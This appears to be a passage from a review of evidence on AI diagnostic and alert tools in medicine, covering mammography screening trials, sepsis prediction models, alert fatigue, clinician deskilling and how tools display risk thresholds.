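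In MASAI, radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers than those working without it, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer (the published rates correspond to 82 with the software and 93 without it). Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 must therefore be cancers that would not have been diagnosed during the follow-up without the software.

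This affects the sensitivity figures too. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which is 338 of 420 with the software and 262 of 355 without it. Each additional cancer found early therefore raises sensitivity, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the software group had also had only 355 cancers due to appear by the end of follow-up, 82 of them interval cancers, its sensitivity would be 77%. The gain would then be about 3 percentage points instead of 7, and could be due to chance.

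The other 65 cancers may still matter a great deal to the women concerned. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and finding them a round earlier could make treatment easier. Both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, the type most often blamed for needless treatment. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which look slow-growing under the microscope and are less likely to appear between screens. Results from the next screening round could help to distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. If radiologists mainly found cancers early, the software group should have fewer left to find.

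Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. By that estimate, a reader could have been expected to find about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the standard group. Many of the rest were faint, hidden by dense tissue or not yet present. They add the same noise to both groups, which makes a real improvement in reading harder to detect.

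There are hints of such an improvement. The software group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The researchers presented these comparisons as descriptive and did not test them statistically.

### What one set of cut-offs leaves open

MASAI tested its cut-offs for using a second reader, showing the marks and adding the extra label together with the visible scores and the instruction to call women back. The trial shows how this combination performed against double reading, but it can't show which part led to the additional cancers being found or what would have happened with a different cut-off.

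If the programme had also sent examinations with scores of 8 and 9 to a second radiologist, this would have added 6,351 readings among the first 39,996 women and reduced the saving from 44% to about 37%. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that a second reading adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. If that applied here, radiologists would find about 3 more cancers with the lower cut-off, or one for every 2,300 additional readings. The true number could be higher, because a second reader would see the software's marks, or lower, because the first reader had already seen them.

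Raising the cut-off so that only examinations with extra-high scores got a second reader would have avoided 2,385 readings, about 5% of the total. Radiologists found 72 cancers in the examinations that would then have had only one reader. The number they would have missed depends on how often the second reader noticed a cancer that the first had passed over, and on whether the first would have been more careful alone. Replaying the scores with a higher cut-off can't show either.

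The software did not analyse the standard group's mammograms during the trial, so that group cannot yet show whether radiologists missed low-scoring cancers because the scores falsely reassured them or because the cancers were hard to detect. Scoring those mammograms now would provide the comparison needed, by showing what share of the cancers at each score two unaided radiologists had found. Few cancers had low scores, however, so even a trial of this size would give only a rough answer for them.

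Radiologists' behaviour may also have changed while the cut-offs stayed the same. Detection was 20% higher with the software among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and grew to trust it as they saw the results of their call-backs. The change is small enough to be due to chance, but if they are right, a trial that ends early could underestimate a tool's effect. Lång and colleagues caution that growing trust could instead turn into over-reliance.

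The cut-offs also may not transfer to other settings. The scale was designed to give a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% of those in MASAI scored 10. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial used one tool and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The type of machine mattered in the Swiss archive study, where cancers scored much lower on one maker's images than on others. Sweden also calls back unusually few women, so radiologists elsewhere might respond differently to the same scores.

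### Other screening trials

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of literature published from 2015 to 2025, found only one randomised trial showing that AI software increases cancer detection. Non-randomised studies of screening programmes have reported larger gains, which the review treats more cautiously.

Two Norwegian trials will test Transpara with different cut-offs. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes the plans.

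| | AIMS 1 | AIMS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | Low scores | Low and medium scores |
| Two radiologists | Medium and high scores | High scores |
| When radiologists see the software's results | Only at a consensus meeting | From the first reading |
| Planned number of women | About 140,000 | About 40,000 |

In AIMS 1, an examination goes to a consensus meeting only if a radiologist has noticed something suspicious. The software cannot flag a cancer that both radiologists have overlooked, so the trial mainly tests whether it is safe for only one radiologist to read examinations with low scores. AIMS 2 resembles MASAI.

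Comparing the two trials will not isolate the effect of the cut-off, because they also differ in what radiologists see and in which regions take part. Isolating it would take a four-group trial that combines each cut-off with each way of showing the results. In England, a trial with nearly 700,000 women began in November 2026 and will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial that large could also randomise the threshold.

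A threshold can also trigger a test directly, without relying on a radiologist to agree with the flag. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial among women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal. A different program scored the mammograms, and women with scores in the top 6.9% could enter the trial, which randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 16.5 in an earlier trial that selected women by breast density. Radiologists might well have dismissed the flags for these cancers if they had only looked at the same mammograms again. The trial's main outcome, advanced cancer within 27 months, is the better test of whether the diagnoses helped.

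The review *Augmentation or erosion?* names colonoscopy as the other field with strong randomised evidence. In colonoscopy, the software draws a box around a possible growth on the live video, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. Some of the trials measured misses directly by examining each patient twice on the same day. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia* (Wallace, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), 230 patients had one examination with the software and one without, in random order. The first examination missed 15.5% of the growths found by the two examinations combined when it used the software, and 32.4% when it did not. Most such growths never become cancer, so halving the misses does not necessarily halve the number of missed cancers. The miss rates also exclude growths that both examinations overlooked.

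### Alerts in hospitals and clinics

Outside screening, tools more often monitor patients' records and alert a clinician when a value crosses a threshold. The simplest alerts need no trained model. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Their blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, had risen enough to meet the standard definition of acute kidney injury. Pop-ups alerted clinicians to the injury in a randomly chosen half of the patients.

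| Within 14 days | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The trial used the same creatinine rule to define the disease and to trigger the alert, so the alert had no false negatives by that definition. It still did not improve patients' outcomes. Clinicians may already have known about many of the injuries, or may have had little effective treatment to offer.

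The higher death rate at the non-teaching hospitals is harder to interpret, because these hospitals contributed only 13% of the patients and subgroups sometimes differ by chance. Still, the difference was large enough that alerts cannot be assumed harmless just because clinicians can ignore them. An alert could, for example, prompt staff to give fluids to patients who do not need them.

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts on acute kidney injury outcomes*, published by the same group in 2023, tested alerts that named the drugs a patient was taking that can harm the kidneys. Clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs in 61.1% of patients with an alert and 55.9% without, so alerts that named the drugs modestly changed what clinicians did. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient received dialysis or died, in 23.1% of patients with an alert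 and 25.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Electrocardiogram models are more directly relevant to missed diagnoses, because they can detect a disease that the clinician does not suspect. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, tested a model that detects a weak heartbeat, which often causes no symptoms at first. They randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams to see the model's results or not. The 22,641 patients had no earlier diagnosis of heart failure. A positive result came with a suggestion to consider an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that can confirm the condition.

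| Within 90 days | Results shown | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| New diagnoses, patients with a positive result | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Echocardiograms, patients with a positive result | 49.6% | 38.1% |

Showing clinicians the results raised diagnoses by about a third, but half of the patients whose clinicians could see a positive result had no echocardiogram within 90 days. The additional scans appear to have been about as productive as the others. Among patients with a positive result, there were roughly 39 new diagnoses for every 100 scans with the results shown and 38 with them hidden. Scanning more of the patients with positive results would therefore probably have found more disease. Lowering the model's threshold would have given clinicians more positive results, each less likely to be correct, when many of the existing ones already went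 without follow-up.

The trial shows clearly that the alert led to more diagnoses, but it did not measure how many were missed. Patients in either group who never had a scan could have had undetected disease, so the trial's data are not enough to calculate the sensitivity of clinicians assisted by the alert.

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that used electrocardiograms to predict which hospital patients were likely to die and alerted their physicians when the predicted risk was high. The trial, in Taiwan, involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The reduction was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, who also received more intensive care when their physicians were alerted.

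This trial is rare evidence that an alert can save lives, but it needs repeating. The confidence interval for the overall reduction in the death rate runs from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, an improbably large effect based on few deaths. The alert also warned physicians that a patient was in danger without naming a disease, and the trial cannot show how many of the lives saved, if any, depended on a diagnosis that the physician would otherwise have missed.

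### Showing a risk or recommending an action

None of the trials of these alerts tested what happens when clinicians see a probability and must choose their own threshold. The best randomised evidence on that comes from anaesthesia, though it concerns prognosis (the chance of a future event) rather than diagnosis. In *Impact of risk assessments on prophylactic antiemetic prescription and the incidence of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned anaesthetists at a Dutch hospital to see or not see each patient's predicted risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery. The display gave no advice about treatment. The analysis covered 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

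Anaesthetists who saw patients' predicted risks of nausea and vomiting gave about twice as many preventive drugs, with the largest increase for high-risk patients, as decision theory recommends. But 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% of the other anaesthetists' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Displaying predicted risks can therefore change decisions in the right direction without changing them enough to help patients noticeably.

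In a follow-up, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments* (2015), Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues showed anaesthetists how much preventive treatment was recommended, alongside the patient's predicted risk. Anaesthetists gave patients at greater risk half a drug more on average than under usual care beforehand. The odds of nausea or vomiting fell by 40% overall and by 55% in high-risk patients.

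The contrast suggests that advice works better than a predicted risk alone, but the follow-up is the weaker of the two studies. It compared 1,483 patients before and after the change, without randomisation, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see either the risk alone or the risk with a recommendation.

A recommendation also loses part of the advantage of a probability, because someone has to set in advance a single risk threshold at which the advice changes for every patient. Clinicians can still depart from the advice, and seeing the probability helps them do so sensibly. A single threshold is a small drawback in preventing nausea, because the drugs are fairly safe and most patients would weigh the harms similarly. Patients may differ more in diagnosis, where the next step may be a biopsy. The clinician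 also has the patient's symptoms and images to combine with the probability, so the risk of counting the same evidence twice is greater than in the Dutch trial.

### Trials of language-model assistance

A language model that answers in prose has no score on which a hospital could set a threshold, so these trials are relevant only to how clinicians use advice. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), physicians made better diagnoses with a model than with conventional resources, whether the model gave its opinion first or second. Physicians with the model were not clearly better than the model alone. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians gave a first answer and then consulted either certified diagnostic software for rheumatology or ordinary search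 tools. The software brought no gain in accuracy over the search tools. Correct diagnoses rose from 22% to 33% with the software and from 23% to 35% without it, although physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 without it. Both trials measured physicians' answers to cases, whereas the study of Penda Health's note-checking program in Nairobi, described in Kim's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), concerns clinicians at work and the benefit to their patients.

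## Observation of tools in routine use

Hospitals adopt most tools without a randomised trial. Researchers then compare patients treated before and after the tool was introduced, or patients whose clinicians used it with patients whose clinicians did not. These studies can include clinicians who have used a tool for years and hundreds of thousands of patients. But the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

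### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

The longest record is for computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

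The software was meant to catch what radiologists overlook, so it placed up to four marks on an average mammogram. Seven of 43 clinics in three American states adopted it between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with the software. The number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. In a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that adopted the software, and sensitivity did not change.

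Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. They adjusted for the women's age, the time since their last mammogram and other differences. They separately analyzed 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with computer-aided detection software and some without it.

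| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity, radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, radiologists who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Among all radiologists, the differences could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit. Among the 107 who read both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it, and chance would not readily explain the gap. Differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain it either, but differences between clinics could, because these radiologists used the software at some sites and not at others. Lehman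 and colleagues advise caution about this result because it came from one of several subgroup analyses.

Suppose, optimistically, that the software could raise radiologists' sensitivity by a fifth. They would then find about one more cancer per 1,000 women, but would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to do so. A mark therefore had at best about a 1 in 2,000 chance of pointing to a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise miss. On that evidence alone, calling the woman back would be right only if a missed cancer were at least about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A mark could still help a radiologist who had not noticed the spot, but it gave almost no reason to reconsider a spot the radiologist had already judged harmless.

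The software may also have done harm by leaving some cancers unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report some visible cancers when the software had not marked them.

Some evidence on this software is more favourable. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial from 2008, concluded that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two without it. The trial compared the software with a second radiologist, whereas the American studies compared it with no software.

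### An alert only when the reader finds nothing

PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues' study of the German screening programme, tested a tool with far fewer prompts, a "safety net" that alerts radiologists only when they are about to read a highly suspicious examination as normal. The developers used archived mammograms to set two thresholds, one to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and the other to trigger the safety net in about 1.5%. They based both thresholds on how often the software would intervene, not directly on a judgement about the harm of a missed cancer.

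Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The screening sites then called back 541 of the women whose alerts were accepted, and 204 had cancer. About ten alerts led to no cancer diagnosis for each one that did, compared with thousands of false marks for each additional cancer in the calculation for the older software. A second radiologist also read every examination and could have sent it to the consensus meeting, so some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have been missed.

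To estimate the overall effect, the researchers compared examinations that at least one radiologist had read with the software with those that both had read without it. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and this nearly made the comparison unusable. Some used it for examinations tagged "normal" in the worklist and switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the old viewer had better zoom. Women with cancer therefore tended to end up in the group read without the software.

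The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with the software, given who read it and whether it carried the "normal" tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the software as without it.

| Per 1,000 women | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
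| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the software (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in call-backs, so the conclusions depend heavily on it. In a check with a made-up intervention that could have no effect, the method gave a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check does not rule out a moderate bias.

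Of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women, 0.6 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Lehman and colleagues had also found more *in situ* cancers with the older software, but no more invasive ones. Some *in situ* cancers would have become dangerous, but others would never have harmed the woman. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it cannot show how many missed diagnoses the software prevented. In particular, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it is not yet known how many of those women had cancer. Follow-up over two to three years should show this.

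The study's counts also allow a rough check for false reassurance. Radiologists using the software found cancer in 20 of 154,891 examinations tagged as normal (0.13 per 1,000). In the comparison group, radiologists found cancer in 25 of 107,164 such examinations (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made radiologists using the software less careful, but they called back slightly more of the women with a "normal" tag (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), which does not fit that explanation. The numbers of cancers are small and these rates are unadjusted.

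*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* suggests that other differences between the groups (confounding) may inflate results like PRAIM's. Detection was 22% higher with AI across five non-randomised studies, compared with 13% higher across three randomised or paired trials. This gap is weak evidence of bias because the confidence interval for the 13% figure runs from 17% lower to 55% higher, and the one randomised trial among the three, MASAI, found a 29% increase.

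### A sepsis alert at its working threshold

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated it at a threshold score of 6 on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

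At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18%. Of these, 843 had sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. A flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by only about 1.9, compared with 14 for the invented tool at its high threshold.

Clinicians were already treating most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly. The alerts could therefore have sped up treatment for at most those 183, or one patient for every 38 flagged, with or without sepsis. The model failed to flag another 1,709 patients with sepsis. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of them, but the area under the ROC curve was only 0.63, so false alarms would have risen almost as fast.

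Epic had reported much better results. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, a research institute at the University of Michigan, attributes the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. The researchers considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations with areas under the curve ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses.

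The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, which was probably a weakness. A clinician who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may give the clinician no new information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

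Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital trains this version on data from its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

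Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the revised version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In each system they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. The shares of patients flagged are approximations derived from the other figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
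|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The revised version was better than the original at every threshold in all four systems. At the same sensitivity, the original had a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14%. The revised version's performance also fell less when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with its area under the curve dropping by no more than 0.03.

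A single national threshold would still work badly, much as one threshold worked badly across different makes of mammography machine. A threshold of 14 in Michigan gave the same sensitivity as a threshold of 37 at Emory, and Michigan had to flag more than twice as large a share of its patients as Emory did to reach that sensitivity.

The revised model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers calculated the 60% sensitivity without patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system. If all of them count as unflagged, sensitivity falls to between 42% and 54%. Clinicians may have recognised many of these patients on arrival, but a hospital cannot rely on the model to find them.

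### Alert fatigue

Counting flagged patients understates the number of alerts that staff could receive, because Epic's model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and the same patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues found that, with the revised version, one in every 21 to 35 scores above the threshold was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Transforming sepsis management* gives a figure of about 109 alerts per true case for the original version, whereas the 2021 evaluation's counts give about 8 flagged patients per true case. Repeated alerts probably explain most of the difference. A hospital can silence repeats for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

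Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less often, or less carefully, to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. Mirugwe links it to a health system where staff reportedly acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. This figure is uncertain because the study cited for it compared general early warning scores, which predict any kind of deterioration, not just sepsis.

A low response rate also does not prove alert fatigue, because if 12% of alerts are correct, a clinician with perfect judgement would reject the other 88%. To measure fatigue, a hospital needs to know what share of correct alerts clinicians dismiss, and whether that share grows as false alerts accumulate. Most override rates count dismissals of correct and false alerts together.

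Clinicians respond to some systems' alerts much more often. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, also predicts sepsis from patients' records. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. *Transforming sepsis management* gives TREWS's positive predictive value as about 27%, close to that of Epic's revised model in Oregon and at Emory. Clinicians may therefore keep looking at alerts even when many are false.

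Mirugwe credits nurses' and doctors' involvement in designing TREWS, but acknowledges other differences between the systems. Clinicians' previous tools may also matter. At a hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a few fixed criteria, such as two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a study of TREWS alerts by Adams and colleagues (2022), which covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Among patients with sepsis, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not.

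Mirugwe calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians may confirm sepsis sooner when its signs are typical, or when the ward is quiet and well staffed, and patients might do better in those conditions anyway. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but adjustment can remove only differences that the records capture. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result concerns the benefit of a prompt response. Some clinicians who responded promptly would have treated the patient just as soon without an alert.

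The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand that gives firmer evidence on timing. With a sepsis alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. Only 3 of the 11 studies in the review measured what happened to patients after an alert system went into use.

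### Tools that check finished readings

Some hospitals run a tool in the background and have it flag a case only when it disagrees with a reading that staff have already completed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version in breast screening. After two radiologists had read each mammogram, the software flagged some of the remaining cases for another review. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. A similar review in the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues found about 1 per 1,000.

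Yesil (2026), in *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors*, describes the same approach for liver CT scans. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, researchers used the LiON system as an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. The system and the radiologists together identified 51 liver lesions that radiologists had overlooked, 15 of them malignant. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to a specialist team or led to a change in treatment.

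The 15 malignant lesions amount to about 1.5 per 1,000 patients. The radiologists had already overlooked these lesions, so their number is a more direct measure of prevented misses than a higher detection rate is. Yesil's summary does not give the number of false alerts radiologists had to review to find them, which a hospital would need to know before choosing a threshold.

Every patient's scan went through the system, so the study had no comparison group. Without one, the number of rescued diagnoses can overstate the benefit, even when each rescue is real. Radiologists who know that a tool will check their work may read less carefully the first time. Suppose that, as a result, they overlook 10 tumours they would otherwise have found, and the tool catches 8 of these along with 7 others. The tool catches 15 tumours, but the net gain is only 5. Nothing suggests that this happened with LiON,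 but only a comparison with patients whose scans were read without the system could rule it out.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

Clinicians who use a tool every day may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for finding growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

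| | Colonoscopies | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors working without the software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance would not readily explain a fall this large. If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors were finding adenomas in about 6 fewer patients per 100 than before.

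The fall may not reflect a loss of skill. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more rushed, or the additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The last row of the table supports this objection, because doctors using the software found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived, even though randomised trials have found that such software increases detection. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed, or any loss of skill outweighed the software's help.

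Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive on days without the software because they were used to its prompts. A missed adenoma harms the patient equally in either case, but a lapse in attention might be quick to correct, while a lost skill would need retraining.

The American mammography data show no sign of such a loss. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the older software had a combined sensitivity of 89.6% without it, slightly above the figure for all unaided readings, even though half of them used it for at least 93% of their mammograms. However, some of their unaided readings may date from before they began using the software, and radiologists may not come to depend on a tool that produces so many false marks. A better test would have clinicians who use a tool and colleagues who have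 never used it assess the same set of cases unaided every few months.

### Diagnoses that nobody records

Missed diagnoses are hard to count in routine data because an undetected disease is usually not recorded. In the earlier example of an invented hospital using the high threshold, clinicians diagnose 165 of the 200 patients with the disease, and the tool has flagged 129 of those 165. A researcher working from the records would count the 35 patients with a missed diagnosis as healthy and calculate the tool's sensitivity as 129 out of 165, or 78%, when it is actually 70%.

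The sepsis studies have trouble counting cases that clinicians missed. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. This definition leaves out patients whose sepsis was never suspected or treated, though an alert should help them most. Breast screening studies can find many missed cancers through cancer registries, because an untreated cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. Missed sepsis is harder to find later because the patient may recover or die within days without anyone recording it.

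The tool can also influence the diagnosis that researchers use to judge it. A sepsis alert may prompt a clinician to order a culture and antibiotics, which can turn a doubtful case into a recorded one and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited, because recorded sepsis stayed at its previous level after the revised model was introduced and because all four systems had already been using alerts from the original.

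*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) examined 102,059 online consultations. The AI tool's list of possible diagnoses included the clinician's final diagnosis 84.2% of the time. But clinicians could see the list before deciding, so the figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the tool suggested a wrong diagnosis and the clinician accepted it, the consultation counted as a success.

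Researchers can avoid this second problem by having specialists make the reference diagnosis without seeing the tool's output. To find unrecorded disease, they would also have to test a random sample of patients whom the tool did not flag and the clinician did not suspect. In the invented hospital, about 3 in every 1,000 such patients have the disease, so even a sample of 1,000 would give only a rough estimate of the number missed.

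## Surveys, liability studies and regulation

In most of the studies described so far, someone other than the clinician chose the threshold and the display. In practice, the manufacturer often chooses both, within limits set by regulators. Clinicians who dismiss a flag may have to defend that decision in court, which could make them more willing to accept flags.

### What deployed tools show

*Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 tools described in journals up to March 2024. It included tools that clinicians used, that researchers had tested in practice or that developers had made publicly available. Of these, 96 displayed a number, which was a probability in 71 cases. About half of the 130 displayed a category, usually a risk level such as "low" or "high", and 33 displayed both a number and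 a category.

Developers often did not explain how they set the boundaries between categories. Only 35 papers described the rule, and 17 of those used thresholds that Gray and colleagues call arbitrary. Another 11 chose thresholds that optimised a statistic such as Youden's index. One tool labelled patients as low-risk whenever their probability was below 50%. A clinician who took "low risk" to mean that no action was needed would be treating a missed case as no worse than a false alarm.

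A displayed probability can also be hard to interpret. One tool for sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) gave the result "30.9% - low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's time asleep. A sentence such as "of 100 similar patients, 31 have sleep apnoea" would remove the ambiguity, but few tools used one. The most common display, used by 68 tools, was a probability with no indication of how uncertain it was.

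Only 34 of the tools were for diagnosis. Many of the others predicted future events, such as complications after surgery, so these proportions may not apply to diagnostic tools.

### Thresholds that buyers cannot change

Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared two commercial tools on 1,707 chest X-rays from a university hospital in Ankara. They used CT scans to establish what each patient had, and counted an abnormality as present only if radiologists could also see it on the X-ray. Both tools ran at the manufacturers' default thresholds because scores and adjustable thresholds "were not available for both tools", which means at least one tool lacked a score, an adjustable threshold or both.

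| Results per patient | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules: sensitivity | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Nodules: specificity | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| Fluid around the lung: sensitivity | 91.3% | 60.5% |
| Fluid around the lung: specificity | 87.1% | 95.5% |

A hospital that mainly wanted to avoid missing nodules would choose tool A. But the researchers could not tell from these figures whether tool A is a better classifier or mostly uses a lower threshold. They would have needed the scores to draw each tool's ROC curve and find out.

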